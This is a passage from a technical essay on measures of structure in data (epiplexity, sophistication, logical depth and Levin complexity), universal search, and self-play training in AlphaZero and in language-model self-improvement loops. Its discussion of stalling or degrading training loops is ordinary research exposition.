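With natural data, more computing usually lets a model find more structure, but Rule 54 is a counterexample. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues had models predict the row after 64 steps. Some predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows. Models that wrote out 16 rows, including the final one, only had to predict four steps of the rule at a time.

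At small budgets, the direct models gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose with the budget as they learned more of the travelling patterns and collisions. Beyond a certain budget, the models with 16 stages gave the shorter one. Total description length and epiplexity both dropped abruptly at that point, probably because these models had learned the short rule and were repeating it. Models with two, four or eight stages never did better than direct prediction.

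The experiment shows that the best model for the same data can become shorter once an observer has enough compute to run it. It doesn't show that a network given only starting and final rows would discover the rule. The researchers made the short solution available by training the staged models on intermediate rows, which they included in their accounting.

Finzi and colleagues base a definition of emergence on this effect. It compares two observers, one with much more time than the other. A process is emergent if both need models of about the same length to predict one step, but the observer with less time needs an ever longer model to predict many steps as the system grows. Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton with travelling patterns called gliders, is a natural candidate. An observer with enough time can run its rule, while one with less has to learn a growing catalogue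 of patterns and what happens when they collide. Nobody has proved that the Game of Life meets the definition.

Someone who can't rerun a program may therefore have much to learn from its output, even when the code alone would be enough for someone who can.

### Does more epiplexity make data more useful?

Finzi and colleagues wrote chess games from Lichess in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. A trivial program can turn one format into the other, so K is the same for both up to a constant. A model that sees the moves first can work out the final position by simple bookkeeping, but predicting moves that lead to a given position is harder. The position-first format had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, although the difference disappeared at small computing budgets.

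They then trained the models further on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. On chess puzzles rated above 2,000, the two orders led to similar accuracy. On position evaluation, where a model sorts positions into nine classes from clearly lost to clearly won, the models that had seen the position first did considerably better. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to a better internal representation of the board. The format may also have helped these models, because each evaluation example begins with a position, as their training games did, while the puzzles consist of move sequences.

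They also compare kinds of data, using models of up to 160 million parameters and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Web text had the highest epiplexity, chess games came next, and small greyscale images had the lowest, even though the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of that information was unpredictable detail in the pixels. This fits the observation that training on text helps with many other tasks, including robot control and formal proofs, while training on images rarely helps as broadly.

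For larger datasets, they use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to how the loss falls as models and training data grow. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as (D₀/D)^β after D tokens, where D₀ and β are fitted constants. The area above the final loss is then

β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1 − β).

For text, the fitted values are β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion. With a trillion tokens and a very large model, the formula gives about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the values are 0.399 and 1.95 million, which give about 5 billion bits. The comparison is rough because a text token is a word or part of one, while an image token here is a single pixel value. The area also grows when a learner improves slowly, so the same data can appear to have more structure if the learner is inefficient.

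*PRECOCIAL* (2026) partly confirms the link with usefulness. It measures the prequential epiplexity of data from 26 programs that generate synthetic training material. Networks trained first on data with higher epiplexity were later better at predicting Wikipedia text. The rank correlation between epiplexity and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was −0.64, while final loss on the synthetic data was almost uncorrelated with perplexity (−0.08). But epiplexity ranked programs less reliably when they came from the same automated search for better generators. In two of three searches, an earlier program had higher epiplexity than the final one, even though the final one gave better results.

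*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses epiplexity to choose data during training. One method uses scaling laws to predict which kinds of text will add the most epiplexity and draws more data from them. The other rewards a data-generating model for increasing a learner's epiplexity. In both cases, higher epiplexity was associated with better performance on other tasks.

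*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) looks for exceptions in which a compression-based score ranks one dataset above another, although pretraining on the lower-ranked dataset gives better accuracy on unfamiliar data. Its score resembles the total description length more than exact epiplexity, so the example is evidence against relying on such estimates rather than against the definition of epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, because it measures how much structure a model has learned, whether or not that structure is relevant to the task. So far, the measure seems useful for comparing broad kinds of data but poor for choosing between similar datasets.

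### Structure for an observer with unlimited time

Sophistication, the length of the program part in a nearly shortest two-part description, attempts a similar separation for single strings and observers with unlimited time. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, state it with a significance level c, which limits the joint length of the program p and its input d:

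|p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c.

The program p holds the structure of x, and d holds the random details. For a record of coin tosses, p only has to copy d, so the sophistication is a small constant. It is also small for the first million digits of pi, because the whole description is short. The halting table for all programs shorter than n bits has about the same K as n coin tosses, but its structure is very complicated.

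Sophistication, measured in bits, and logical depth, measured in steps, are almost equivalent. The busy beaver function, which gives the longest running time of any halting program of a given length, converts one into the other. If a string has a sophistication of k bits, its logical depth is roughly the busy beaver value for k, apart from logarithmic changes to k and to the significance level.

Half of the proof is short. Suppose p and d describe x as above. Since p halts on every input, another program can run p to completion on every input of the same length as d. That program needs only p and the length of d, so it is slightly longer than p, and it runs for at least as long as p takes to print x from d. Therefore p and d, which form a nearly shortest description of x, produce x in no more time than a halting program of about |p| bits can run. The other half of the proof shows that the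 depth of a highly sophisticated string cannot be much less than this bound.

Like logical depth, sophistication has the weakness that it can change abruptly with the significance level c. For some strings, a slight increase in c lowers sophistication by three quarters of the string's length.

Effective complexity, which Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd introduced, is a closely related measure that uses probability distributions instead of programs with inputs. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) defines it precisely, treating a distribution as a theory of how x came about. A theory's total information is its K plus its entropy. A good theory has a total close to K(x) and makes x a typical outcome. The effective complexity of x is the lowest K of any good theory. Random strings have low effective complexity, but some strings of length n have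 an effective complexity close to n.

Strings with high effective complexity are far too deep for any real process to have made them from a short description. Let f be a simple function that grows extremely fast, such as a tower of n powers of n. Suppose x has a nearly shortest program that halts within f(n) steps, where n is approximately the program's length in bits. Then the uniform distribution over all strings that programs of up to n bits print within f(n) steps is a good theory of x. Describing this distribution takes only n and f, which for a string with a K of a million bits is a few dozen bits plus a constant. Hence, if the effective complexity of x is much higher than this, its depth must exceed f(n). Ay and colleagues prove this for strings that meet a technical condition satisfied by most strings.

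These measures therefore assign almost no structure to anything that a short program can produce in feasible time. The same holds for processes that use random bits. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) considers a short program that tosses coins and prints x. The set of all outputs about as probable as x is a simple model, because the program and a rough probability are enough to describe it. With overwhelming probability, x is a typical member of that set, so its sophistication is low. This argument fails if the observer has limited time, because listing the set may take too long. The paper therefore suggests time-limited versions of sophistication, and epiplexity can be seen as one such version for random sources.

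### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and colleagues wanted a measure that tracks how complexity changes as cream mixes into coffee. The cup is easy to describe before mixing and after the liquids have mixed completely, but the swirls and tendrils in between make it harder to describe. Entropy only increases during mixing, so it cannot track this rise and fall in complexity.

Their model is a square grid in which the top half starts as cream and the bottom half as coffee. At each step, one randomly chosen pair of neighbouring, differing cells swaps places. To estimate entropy, they compress the grid with gzip and record the file size. To estimate structure, they first replace each cell with the average of a small square around it and round the averages to three levels (coffee, cream or mixed), then compress the result. This blurring removes random detail and leaves the large-scale pattern.

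The entropy estimate kept rising, while the estimate of structure rose and then fell. The peak in structure grew in proportion to the grid's side length, and the time to reach it grew with the square of that length.

But a second version of the automaton showed a similar rise and fall although it has almost no large-scale structure. In this version, the cream particles move independently, and any number can occupy the same cell. If the left and right edges of the grid are joined, the expected amount of cream depends only on the row, and a program can calculate it from the side of the grid n and the time t. When the blurring squares are large enough, the actual amounts are almost certainly close to the expected ones. After small corrections to the shades, describing the blurred image therefore takes at most

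log n + log t + O(1) bits.

For a grid with a side of 100 cells after 10,000 steps, that is about 20 bits plus a constant.

Rounding had caused the apparent structure. Where a row's average lay near the boundary between two levels, small random fluctuations pushed cells into one level or the other, and the compressor had to record each of these fluctuations. Aaronson and colleagues then used seven levels and moved cells one level towards the majority in their row. This removed the apparent structure from the version with independent particles but left the rise and fall in the version with swaps.

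That makes it more likely that swapping cells really does create structure for a while, but doesn't prove it. The size of a compressed file is only an upper bound on K, and a better compressor might produce a shorter description of the tendrils. Proving that the blurred image becomes complex would require a lower bound, which Aaronson and colleagues left as an open problem.

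## Universal search: trading running time for missing knowledge

The measures so far describe objects that already exist. To improve itself, a program has to find something it doesn't yet have, such as a proof or a faster algorithm. If it can check candidates reliably, brute force will find one eventually. Levin (1973), in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, sketched a form of brute force that is as fast as any method can be, up to a constant factor. He later traced the idea to his excitement about Kolmogorov's work. A universal machine gives a definition of complexity that is optimal up to a constant, and he noticed that a similar construction gives an optimal search algorithm. The two-page paper also introduced what are now called NP-complete problems.

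### Giving every program a share of the time

Universal search tries out programs instead of answers. It runs every program on the problem at once and gives each a share of the computing time that halves with every added bit of length. No computer can run infinitely many programs in parallel, so Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, describe the method in phases:

1. Start with phase k = 1.
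2. Run every program p of up to k bits on the problem for 2^(k − |p|) steps.
3. Check any answer that a program prints, and stop if it is correct. The check counts towards that program's steps.
4. If no program has succeeded, increase k by one and return to step 2.

In phase 10, a program of 10 bits gets one step, a program of 7 bits gets 8, and a program of 3 bits gets 128. Programs that never halt don't stall the search, because each run ends when its time is up.

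Suppose some program of ℓ bits finds an answer, and finding and checking it take t steps in total. Nobody has to know which program this is. It succeeds in the first phase for which 2^(k − ℓ) is at least t, so k is less than ℓ + log t + 1. Phase k takes at most 2^k steps altogether, because programs are self-delimiting and their values of 2^(−|p|) therefore add up to at most 1. All the phases up to k together take fewer than 2^(k + 1) steps. The search therefore ends within

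4 · 2^ℓ · t

steps, apart from the overhead of simulating the programs.

If a 20-bit solver needs a million steps, including the check, it succeeds by phase 40, because a million is just under 2²⁰. The whole search then takes at most 2⁴¹ steps (about 2 × 10¹²), or 37 minutes at a billion steps per second. If someone already knows the solver's first ten bits, the search can skip every program that begins differently. Only ten bits remain to be found, so the limit falls by a factor of about a thousand, to 2³¹ steps, or about two seconds.

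Few useful programs are as short as 20 bits. Schaul and Schmidhuber point out that even a 50-bit solver means a slowdown by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The generator for five-piece chess endings mentioned earlier is about 136,000 bits long. Even if a tenth of that length were enough, the factor would be more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰.

Schaul and Schmidhuber's remedy is to search in a language that gives short codes to programs people already expect to work. They tested this on 100 logical formulas with 250 variables, half of which had no solution. They used a fast solver that never halts on a formula without a solution and a slower one that can handle both kinds. They gave the slower solver the code 11 and the faster one the codes 01, 001, 0001 and so on, each with a different random seed. This combination never takes more than three times as long as the better solver alone, but it is no longer universal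 because it can only find these two solvers. A language that can express more kinds of program has to give most of them longer codes.

### Levin complexity

Since the bound holds for every program that solves the problem, the cost of the search depends on the program with the smallest product of 2^ℓ and t. Levin complexity is the logarithm of that product:

Kt(x) = the smallest |p| + log t for which U(p) = x within t steps.

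Antunes and colleagues also give a conditional version, in which the program can read a second string whose length isn't counted. If that string is the problem and x is an answer, universal search finds x in at most about 4 · 2^(Kt(x)) steps, provided that t includes the time to check the answer. In the example, Kt is at most 40 bits, or 30 for someone who already knows ten bits of the solver. K^t(x) is a different quantity that counts only program length, under a fixed time limit.

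Kt is computable, unlike K. Kt(x) is at most |x| + log |x| plus a constant, because a program can simply copy out x. Any program that does better must be shorter than this bound and finish within a known time, so we need to try only finitely many runs.

For the seven-piece chess table, the generator has at most 8 million bits, and its running time of 10¹⁹ steps adds 63 more. A program that contains the finished files has about 147 trillion bits, and the time to copy them adds 47. Kt therefore strongly favours the generator. That is the right choice for someone who would have to find either program by guessing its bits, but not for Lichess, which already has the files.

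Kt treats one bit of program as equivalent to a doubling of running time. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett says an advantage of logical depth is that it imposes no "arbitrary rate of exchange" between the strength of the evidence for a long history and the length of that history. In the hash chain, storing one intermediate value adds 256 bits to the program and cuts the number of rounds from 2⁴⁰ to 2¹². At Kt's fixed rate, the saved time is worth only 28 bits, so the slow program has the lower total, and the single number does not show how shallow the transcript is at higher significance levels.

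His objection applies to Kt as a measure of how an object came about. But when Kt is used to measure the time a search takes, its exchange rate between program length and running time is not arbitrary, because each unknown bit doubles the number of programs to try.

### Can a short program search for a superintelligence?

Some people argue that a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) must have a short description. A program could go through all programs, test each one on hard questions, and print the first that answers them correctly. The search loop and the questions would probably fit into a megabyte, so some superintelligent program would have a K of at most 8 million bits plus a constant, however long its own code was.

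This is correct for K, provided that some program passes the test and that only a superintelligent program can pass. If the search proceeds in phases, candidates that never halt can't block it, so it eventually prints some program w that passes. The search program is therefore a description of w. The argument covers only w, and a superintelligent program that engineers had trained on a large amount of data might have a much higher K.

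This search can take far too long to be practical. Suppose the easiest program to find has a million bits and needs 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion, to pass the test. The bound on the search time is then 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰³² steps, a number with about 301,000 digits. A computer running a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 2¹¹⁸ steps, enough to guarantee finding an 86-bit solver with the same running time. Eighty-six bits is less than eleven typed characters.

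The search program may be much shorter than the million-bit program it finds, but the logarithm of its running time is about a million. Using the search program as a description of w therefore lowers K without lowering Kt. Nobody knows the Kt of the easiest superintelligent program to find, and the argument from K gives no useful limit on it.

The argument also depends on the test, which needs enough varied questions and a strict time limit. A program of a few lines could print every string of up to a million bits, including any superintelligent program of that size, but without a test, picking that program out would generally take about as many bits as writing it down. If the test is a fixed list of questions, the first program to pass might just contain the answers. If the answers can be checked but there is no time limit, universal search itself passes, although its code is very short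 and it may take longer than the age of the universe to answer one question.

Good judgement is harder to check than a factorisation or a formal proof. A test could compare forecasts with what later happens, but the program running it would then receive outside information and no longer be closed. If the superintelligence must also have goals that people would accept, the test has to specify those goals, which adds to the length of the search program. Nobody knows how long that description would be.

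### How much time past data can save

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) extends the example of the ten known bits to learning from data. It considers tasks with a checker, such as proving a theorem in a formal system or writing code that passes given tests. Universal search would eventually solve any such task that has a solution, so past data can only reduce the time needed to find one.

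Achille and Soatto model the solver as a random process, such as a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It produces a solution path h with probability ν(h), and the path takes T(h) steps. The number of steps alone is a poor measure of effort. To find an n-bit password, a program could guess the first k bits and try every possibility for the rest. Each run would take about 2^(n − k) steps, but only one run in 2ᵏ would succeed. Achille and Soatto therefore use the ratio T(h)/ν(h), which they call proper time. In this example it is about 2ⁿ for every k. They show that a deterministic search can find h in at most twice its proper time if it keeps many partial solutions open and always extends the most promising one.

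Sampling attempts and running each to completion can be much worse, because rare attempts can take so long that the average time is infinite, even if every attempt eventually ends. Dividing each attempt's probability by its running time would solve this, but the running times are usually unknown in advance. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, a probability distribution that favours short, fast programs, is closely related.

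A path with probability ν(h) has a code of ℓ(h) = log 1/ν(h) bits, so its proper time is 2^(ℓ(h)) · T(h), which has the same form as Levin's bound. Now let the solver use past data D, through training, through a prompt or by looking things up. The code length changes to ℓ(h|D). When we divide the old proper time by the new one, T(h) cancels, which leaves

log(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D).

The right-hand side is how many bits shorter the description of the solution becomes when the data are given. If the model compresses as well as any program could, this becomes K(h) − K(h|D), the algorithmic information that the data share with the solution. Achille and Soatto take this as the best speed-up learning can achieve in the long run. Ten well-chosen bits in a prompt, such as a hint about which technique to try, would make the search 1,024 times faster.

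The equation follows almost directly from the definition of proper time, so it depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes a checker is available, but Achille and Soatto acknowledge that most real problems also involve learning what counts as success. It also compares the time needed to find the same path before and after learning, so it does not count the additional gain if the solver learns from the data to take a shorter path or to replace a long calculation with a single step.

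The version with K also leaves out the time it takes to learn from the data. If D contains the product of two large primes and the solution consists of those primes, the formula gives nearly the largest possible speed-up, but the learner would have to factor the product first to achieve it.

A real model can also gain more than K(h) − K(h|D) suggests. Suppose the solution requires a million binary digits of pi, and a network that lacks a formula for pi treats them as random. Storing the digits saves this network about a million bits, but the algorithmic information they share with the solution is at most about the length of a short program for pi. K(h) − K(h|D) therefore does not limit the speed-up for a solver that cannot use that program.

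Achille and Soatto derive a further limit for data and tasks drawn independently from the same process q. The data are informative about a new solution only through q, so the K-based speed-up is at most K(q) bits. They conclude that there is little to learn from simple processes and the most from complex ones. This limit is very loose in practice, since a process with a K of only 1,000 bits would allow a speed-up by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

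Human text doesn't seem to have a fixed limit of this kind. In measurements the paper cites, the information shared by two neighbouring passages of n tokens grows roughly as n^0.8. If solution paths behave the same way, training gives a larger speed-up on longer paths, and with enough training data the logarithm of that speed-up grows as the 0.8th power of the path's length.

The same equation gives the minimum information a solver must learn from data to finish in time. If a task takes 2⁴⁰ steps without any data and the solver has a budget of 2³⁰ steps, it must learn at least ten bits. With a budget of 2⁴⁰, it doesn't need to learn any. Achille and Soatto infer that models trained only to give correct answers could, with enough computing power, become "savants" that solve everything by brute force and learn no methods they could use elsewhere. They recommend penalising running time during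 training. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how close any real model comes to this extreme.

### Optimality up to a constant

Let A be any later version of a self-improving program, and suppose that A solves every instance x of some checkable problem in T_A(x) steps, including the check. If A has a fixed length of ℓ bits, universal search solves x in at most about 4 · 2^ℓ · T_A(x) steps. The factor 4 · 2^ℓ is the same for every x, so if A's running time grows with the square of the input's length, the running time of universal search grows no faster.

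A self-improver therefore can't achieve a better growth rate on such problems than a search program that fits on a page. Producing new versions endlessly doesn't help, because the closed program that produces them also has a fixed length. If P equalled NP, universal search would find a witness in polynomial time for every formula that has one, even if nobody knew which of its programs was finding them.

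But the constant leaves enormous room for improvement. Suppose a 1,000-bit solver takes n² steps on an input of n bits, while trying every answer takes about 2ⁿ. A short program can try every answer, so universal search is never much slower than that. The n² solver also gives a bound on universal search's running time, but this bound is the lower of the two only when inputs are slightly longer than 1,000 bits, and by then it exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. The theorem about growth rates therefore allows a self-improver to go from exponential time to n² steps on every input that anyone could actually process.

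A program that keeps the solvers it finds can avoid the full constant-factor slowdown after the first problem. After finding the 20-bit solver in 37 minutes, it could store that solver and reserve half its time for running it on later problems. If the solver works on them too, each takes about two million steps, or two milliseconds. This requires no outside data, and it raises K by at most about the logarithm of the number of steps taken. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver extends universal search in this way, reusing earlier solutions across a series of tasks. Schaul and Schmidhuber report that it learned general solvers for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle relatively quickly, after other learning algorithms had repeatedly failed.

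*The fastest and shortest algorithm for all well-defined problems* (Hutter, 2002) replaces the multiplicative constant with an additive one. It combines a search through programs with a search for proofs that they are correct and run within a stated time. The resulting algorithm is almost as fast as the fastest provably correct one, apart from a fixed delay for each problem type. It doesn't need a quick way to check answers, but the delay can be enormous. It also never uses a program without a proof of correctness and running time.

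Schmidhuber's Gödel machine spends running time searching for improvements to its own code. As *Gödel Machines* describes it, the machine starts with a proof searcher based on universal search and may rewrite any part of itself, including the searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber estimates that Hutter's fixed designs are slowed by constant factors that are typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and the Gödel machine could in principle remove such factors from its own code. But it can only make improvements that it can prove useful within its available time and memory, and it has to find the first proof with the slow searcher it started with.

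## AlphaZero and self-play without outside data

A Gödel machine changes its code only after it has proved that the change will help. AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a much easier test. It plays games against itself, and the rules determine who has won. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way, without studying human games.

### Nine hours of chess

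*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the chess knowledge built into AlphaZero. The program had the exact rules, and its inputs and outputs were laid out like a chessboard. It also had the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much it explores, and a maximum game length, after which the game counts as a draw. It had no opening book, endgame tables or advice about good positions.

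AlphaZero's neural network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It reads a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats these steps:

1. Before each move, simulate 800 continuations under the rules, using p and v to decide which ones to explore. Moves that lead to better positions get more visits, and the shares of visits form a second set of move probabilities, π.
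2. Choose a move according to π and continue until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
3. Adjust the network's weights θ to reduce the error, and use the new weights in later games.

The error for a position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term shrinks as the estimate v approaches the actual result, and the second shrinks as p approaches π. The third, with a small constant c, keeps the weights from growing too large. Because the search looks ahead, π is usually a better guide than p, the network's first guess. Training the network toward π therefore improves it, which makes the next search stronger too.

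The chess run lasted nine hours and took 700,000 training steps, with 4,096 positions per step. In that time, 5,000 of Google's first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips for neural networks, generated 44 million games. That comes to 45,000 TPU-hours, or about five years on a single chip. A smaller group of newer chips trained the network. The 2017 paper lists 64 of them, but the final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), lists 16.

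After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, at one second per move. In a match of 1,000 longer games, the fully trained version won 155 and lost 6. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million (DeepMind, 2018), and won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Training, like building an endgame table, is a long computation that reduces the work needed during every later game, although the network's evaluations, unlike the table's entries, can be wrong.

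### Measuring the trained network

The original run used random numbers and thousands of processors, so it was not a closed program. We can make a closed version by taking the random numbers from a pseudorandom generator with a fixed 128-bit seed and fixing the order in which the processors' results arrive. The weights Wₙ after n training steps then satisfy

K(Wₙ) ≤ |code| + |seed| + log n + 2 log log n + O(1).

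The code contains the rules, the network design, the search and the learning algorithm. A megabyte, or 8 million bits, should be ample. The number 700,000 takes about 30 bits, and a run a hundred times as long would add only seven or eight more.

The network is much larger. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as 20 residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. Each block has two layers of 256 filters, as in AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, and each filter covers a 3-by-3 square of cells. The blocks therefore have 20 × 2 × 256 × 256 × 9 weights, or about 24 million. At 32 bits per weight, the file is about 770 million bits, or 96 megabytes. The bound on its K is about 1% of that.

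The K of the original file may be much higher, because the unpredictable timing of thousands of processors could have left random bits in the weights. Those bits don't explain how well AlphaZero plays, since the final paper reports similar strength in all independent runs. Some outside experience entered through the code. For example, Silver and colleagues reused search settings that AlphaGo Zero's developers had tuned on Go, but each such setting takes only a few dozen bits to write down.

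Other measures can rise much more during training. One is K^t with a limit of one minute, which is long enough to copy 96 megabytes but far too short to train the network. Before training, a fast program can produce the random starting weights from the seed, so their K^t is at most a few million bits. After training, the shortest known program that meets the limit contains the finished weights, so the network's computational depth could be as high as about 760 million bits. The true figure is probably lower because the weights may be compressible, and nobody has a matching lower bound. The exact file also holds more detail than the network needs to play chess, since a copy with 8 bits per weight would take up a quarter of the space and might play almost as well.

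Logical depth plausibly rises to about the length of the training run. In the hash chain, storing a single 256-bit value removed almost all of the depth. Here, a program that skips most of the training has to store an intermediate network of up to 770 million bits, even though the training code and a step number are enough to regenerate it. If there is no quicker way to reach the same weights, the network therefore stays deep up to a significance level of hundreds of millions of bits. This depth is not evidence of skill, because the weights would probably be just as deep if someone reversed the scoring so that the network learned to lose.

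Epiplexity is the length of the best model that an observer can run. It applies to random sources, so we measure it on the games that the network plays rather than on its fixed weights. An untrained network's games contain little to learn beyond the rules. To predict a trained network's moves, an observer with time to run the network but not to train it needs a model that contains much of what the network has learned. An observer with time to repeat the training needs only the short program that trains the network. Epiplexity should therefore rise during training for the first observer and stay low for the second. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to make this distinction, but they measured chess games from Lichess, so they don't give a figure for this difference.

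### Learning from invented programs

A chess program that plays itself doesn't need problems from outside, because its opponent improves along with it. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tried self-play without a game, using two small transformers that started from random weights. The generator writes programs for a minimal universal machine, and the learner predicts their output byte by byte.

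To reward the generator for useful programs, Cowsik and colleagues calculate how each program's output would change the learner's weights, and compare this with how the weights have moved over the second half of training so far. The closer the match, the higher the reward. Rewarding difficulty would fail, because a program can make its output as hard to predict as possible by adding random bytes. Such noise should push the weights in unrelated directions, and outputs that the learner has already mastered would hardly change them. The team chose this reward after trying several others on a small scale.

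They then tested the learner on natural data, including web text, images, speech, music and DNA, without training it on any of them. Its loss followed the formula

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computing and the other three numbers are fitted separately for each kind of data. For web text, α was 0.123, compared with published values of 0.048 to 0.099 for models trained directly on text. For source code in the language C, it was 0.116, compared with 0.17. An exponent of 0.123 means that halving the part of the loss that self-play can remove takes about 280 times as much computing. A similar exponent doesn't mean a similar loss, because E includes everything about the data that self-play cannot teach.

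The learner improved much more slowly when the team replaced the adaptive generator with a fixed distribution that favours short programs. Self-play had produced a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, while drawing from the fixed distribution would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. Longer self-play also produced better training data. When new learners with a million parameters were each trained on the same amount of data, those given programs from longer runs extracted more epiplexity and then predicted text, images and audio better.

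Self-play also shortened later training. After self-play, a model with 24.4 million parameters needed 421 million tokens to finish learning from a set of images, compared with 588 million when it started from random weights. The advantage in loss from self-play had narrowed considerably by the end, and the comparison excludes the computation used for self-play.

These models are tiny by current standards, and they were not entirely isolated from natural data, because Cowsik and colleagues chose training settings such as the learning rate based on the loss on web text and DNA. Choosing one of 1,000 settings conveys at most ten bits, which is far too few to teach a model English, though even a few bits can speed up a search. A simpler method, which generates data from random grammars, did better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

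### Rewards that lead to repetition or noise

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* compares rewards more directly. Its experiments start with two copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, one as the generator and the other as the learner. After the learner trains on a new batch of generated text, the generator receives a reward equal to the drop in the learner's loss on all the text generated so far. This reward approximates the gain in epiplexity.

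Two other rewards failed in the ways one would expect. When the generator received a reward for text that was easy to predict, 47% of its four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 3% in real web text. When its reward depended only on the latest batch, its output approached noise. Under the original GPT-2, that output had about three times the perplexity (a measure of how hard text is to predict) of text from the epiplexity-guided generator.

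The epiplexity reward raised the learner's average score on seven language tasks from 73.9 to 76.7. Most of this gain didn't require the reward, since text from an unchanging generator raised the score to 76.0. The learner also became slightly worse at predicting real web text. When generator and learner started from random weights, the method brought no improvement. The gains therefore depend on what GPT-2 had already learned from human writing. Cowsik and colleagues did obtain transfer from random weights, using a different reward and a universal machine.

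Researchers can also use epiplexity to choose among human texts, which avoids the problem of inventing data. A model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on 15 billion tokens from 30 kinds of text. It averaged 43.3% on ten tasks when epiplexity guided the selection, 42.8% with the best earlier method, and 42.2% when each kind of text appeared in proportion to its size.

### Why self-play loops stall

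*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one language model, the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, both invents programming tasks and solves them. The experiment follows Absolute Zero, an earlier system that checks answers by running code. In some tasks the model must predict a program's output, and in others it must find an input that produces a given output. In the hardest kind, induction, it must write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

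Over nine rounds, the solver's reward rose on all three kinds of task, but the estimated epiplexity of the tasks did not rise steadily. For induction, the figures were:

| Round | Solver reward | Epiplexity (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.296 | 75.7 |
| 2 | −0.282 | 76.7 |
| 3 | −0.273 | 458.9 |
| 4 | −0.227 | 459.6 |
| 5 | −0.157 | 76.5 |
| 6 | −0.197 | 76.7 |
| 7 | −0.188 | 462.1 |
| 8 | −0.188 | 77.2 |
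| 9 | −0.150 | 474.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the reward can keep rising even after the loop has stopped producing anything new to learn. The jumps in the estimate may come partly from how it is measured. The estimate depends on how many passes the model has made through the data when the total description is shortest, so a small change in the data could move that point and change the estimate sharply. This would explain why the values cluster around two levels.

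A self-play loop can therefore stop improving the model even when its checker is exact. The proposer can drift towards tasks that the solver cannot learn from, or towards tasks that are too easy. Absolute Zero's developers found that their proposer tended to propose programs that simply return their input. Even good tasks stop helping if the model is too small to learn more structure or has too little time to reason about each task. Liu and colleagues suggest enlarging the model as training proceeds and updating the proposer whenever the solver improves.

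Without a checker, mistakes can reinforce themselves. In a system called R-Zero, a language model answers each invented question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Suppose a question has two plausible answers. If the model gives the right one 60% of the time, the majority of nine independent answers is right 73% of the time, so training on it helps. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time, and training usually strengthens the mistake. R-Zero's reward for the questioner makes this worse. It is

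1 − 2|a − ½|,

where a is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, and the system subtracts a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, so with two plausible answers it favours the questions on which the vote is least reliable.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a model with four billion parameters. After each round, they fitted a small language model to the generated questions and answers and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. This difference fell to zero in round 3. Accuracy on unseen mathematics questions peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. Wang and colleagues propose stopping when the difference stays near zero for two rounds. Their measure could miss some failures, because noise is also hard to predict and would look like new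 content.

Errors in a self-improvement loop can spread beyond the task used for training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "data autophagy" for the loss of variety and quality when a system selects badly and keeps reusing its own output. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites evidence that a model's score on its target task can keep rising while its answers become less varied and its performance on unfamiliar tasks falls.

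### Must closed training degrade?

Suppose a language model generates text and its successor trains only to imitate that text. The successor would be identical to the first model if it had unlimited samples and perfect training. With a limited sample, it differs by chance, and there is no reason for those differences to be improvements. Rare content is especially likely to be lost. If the first model uses an expression in one text out of 1,000 and the successor trains on 1,000 texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A successor that matches its sample exactly will then never use the expression, and neither will any later model that imitates that successor.

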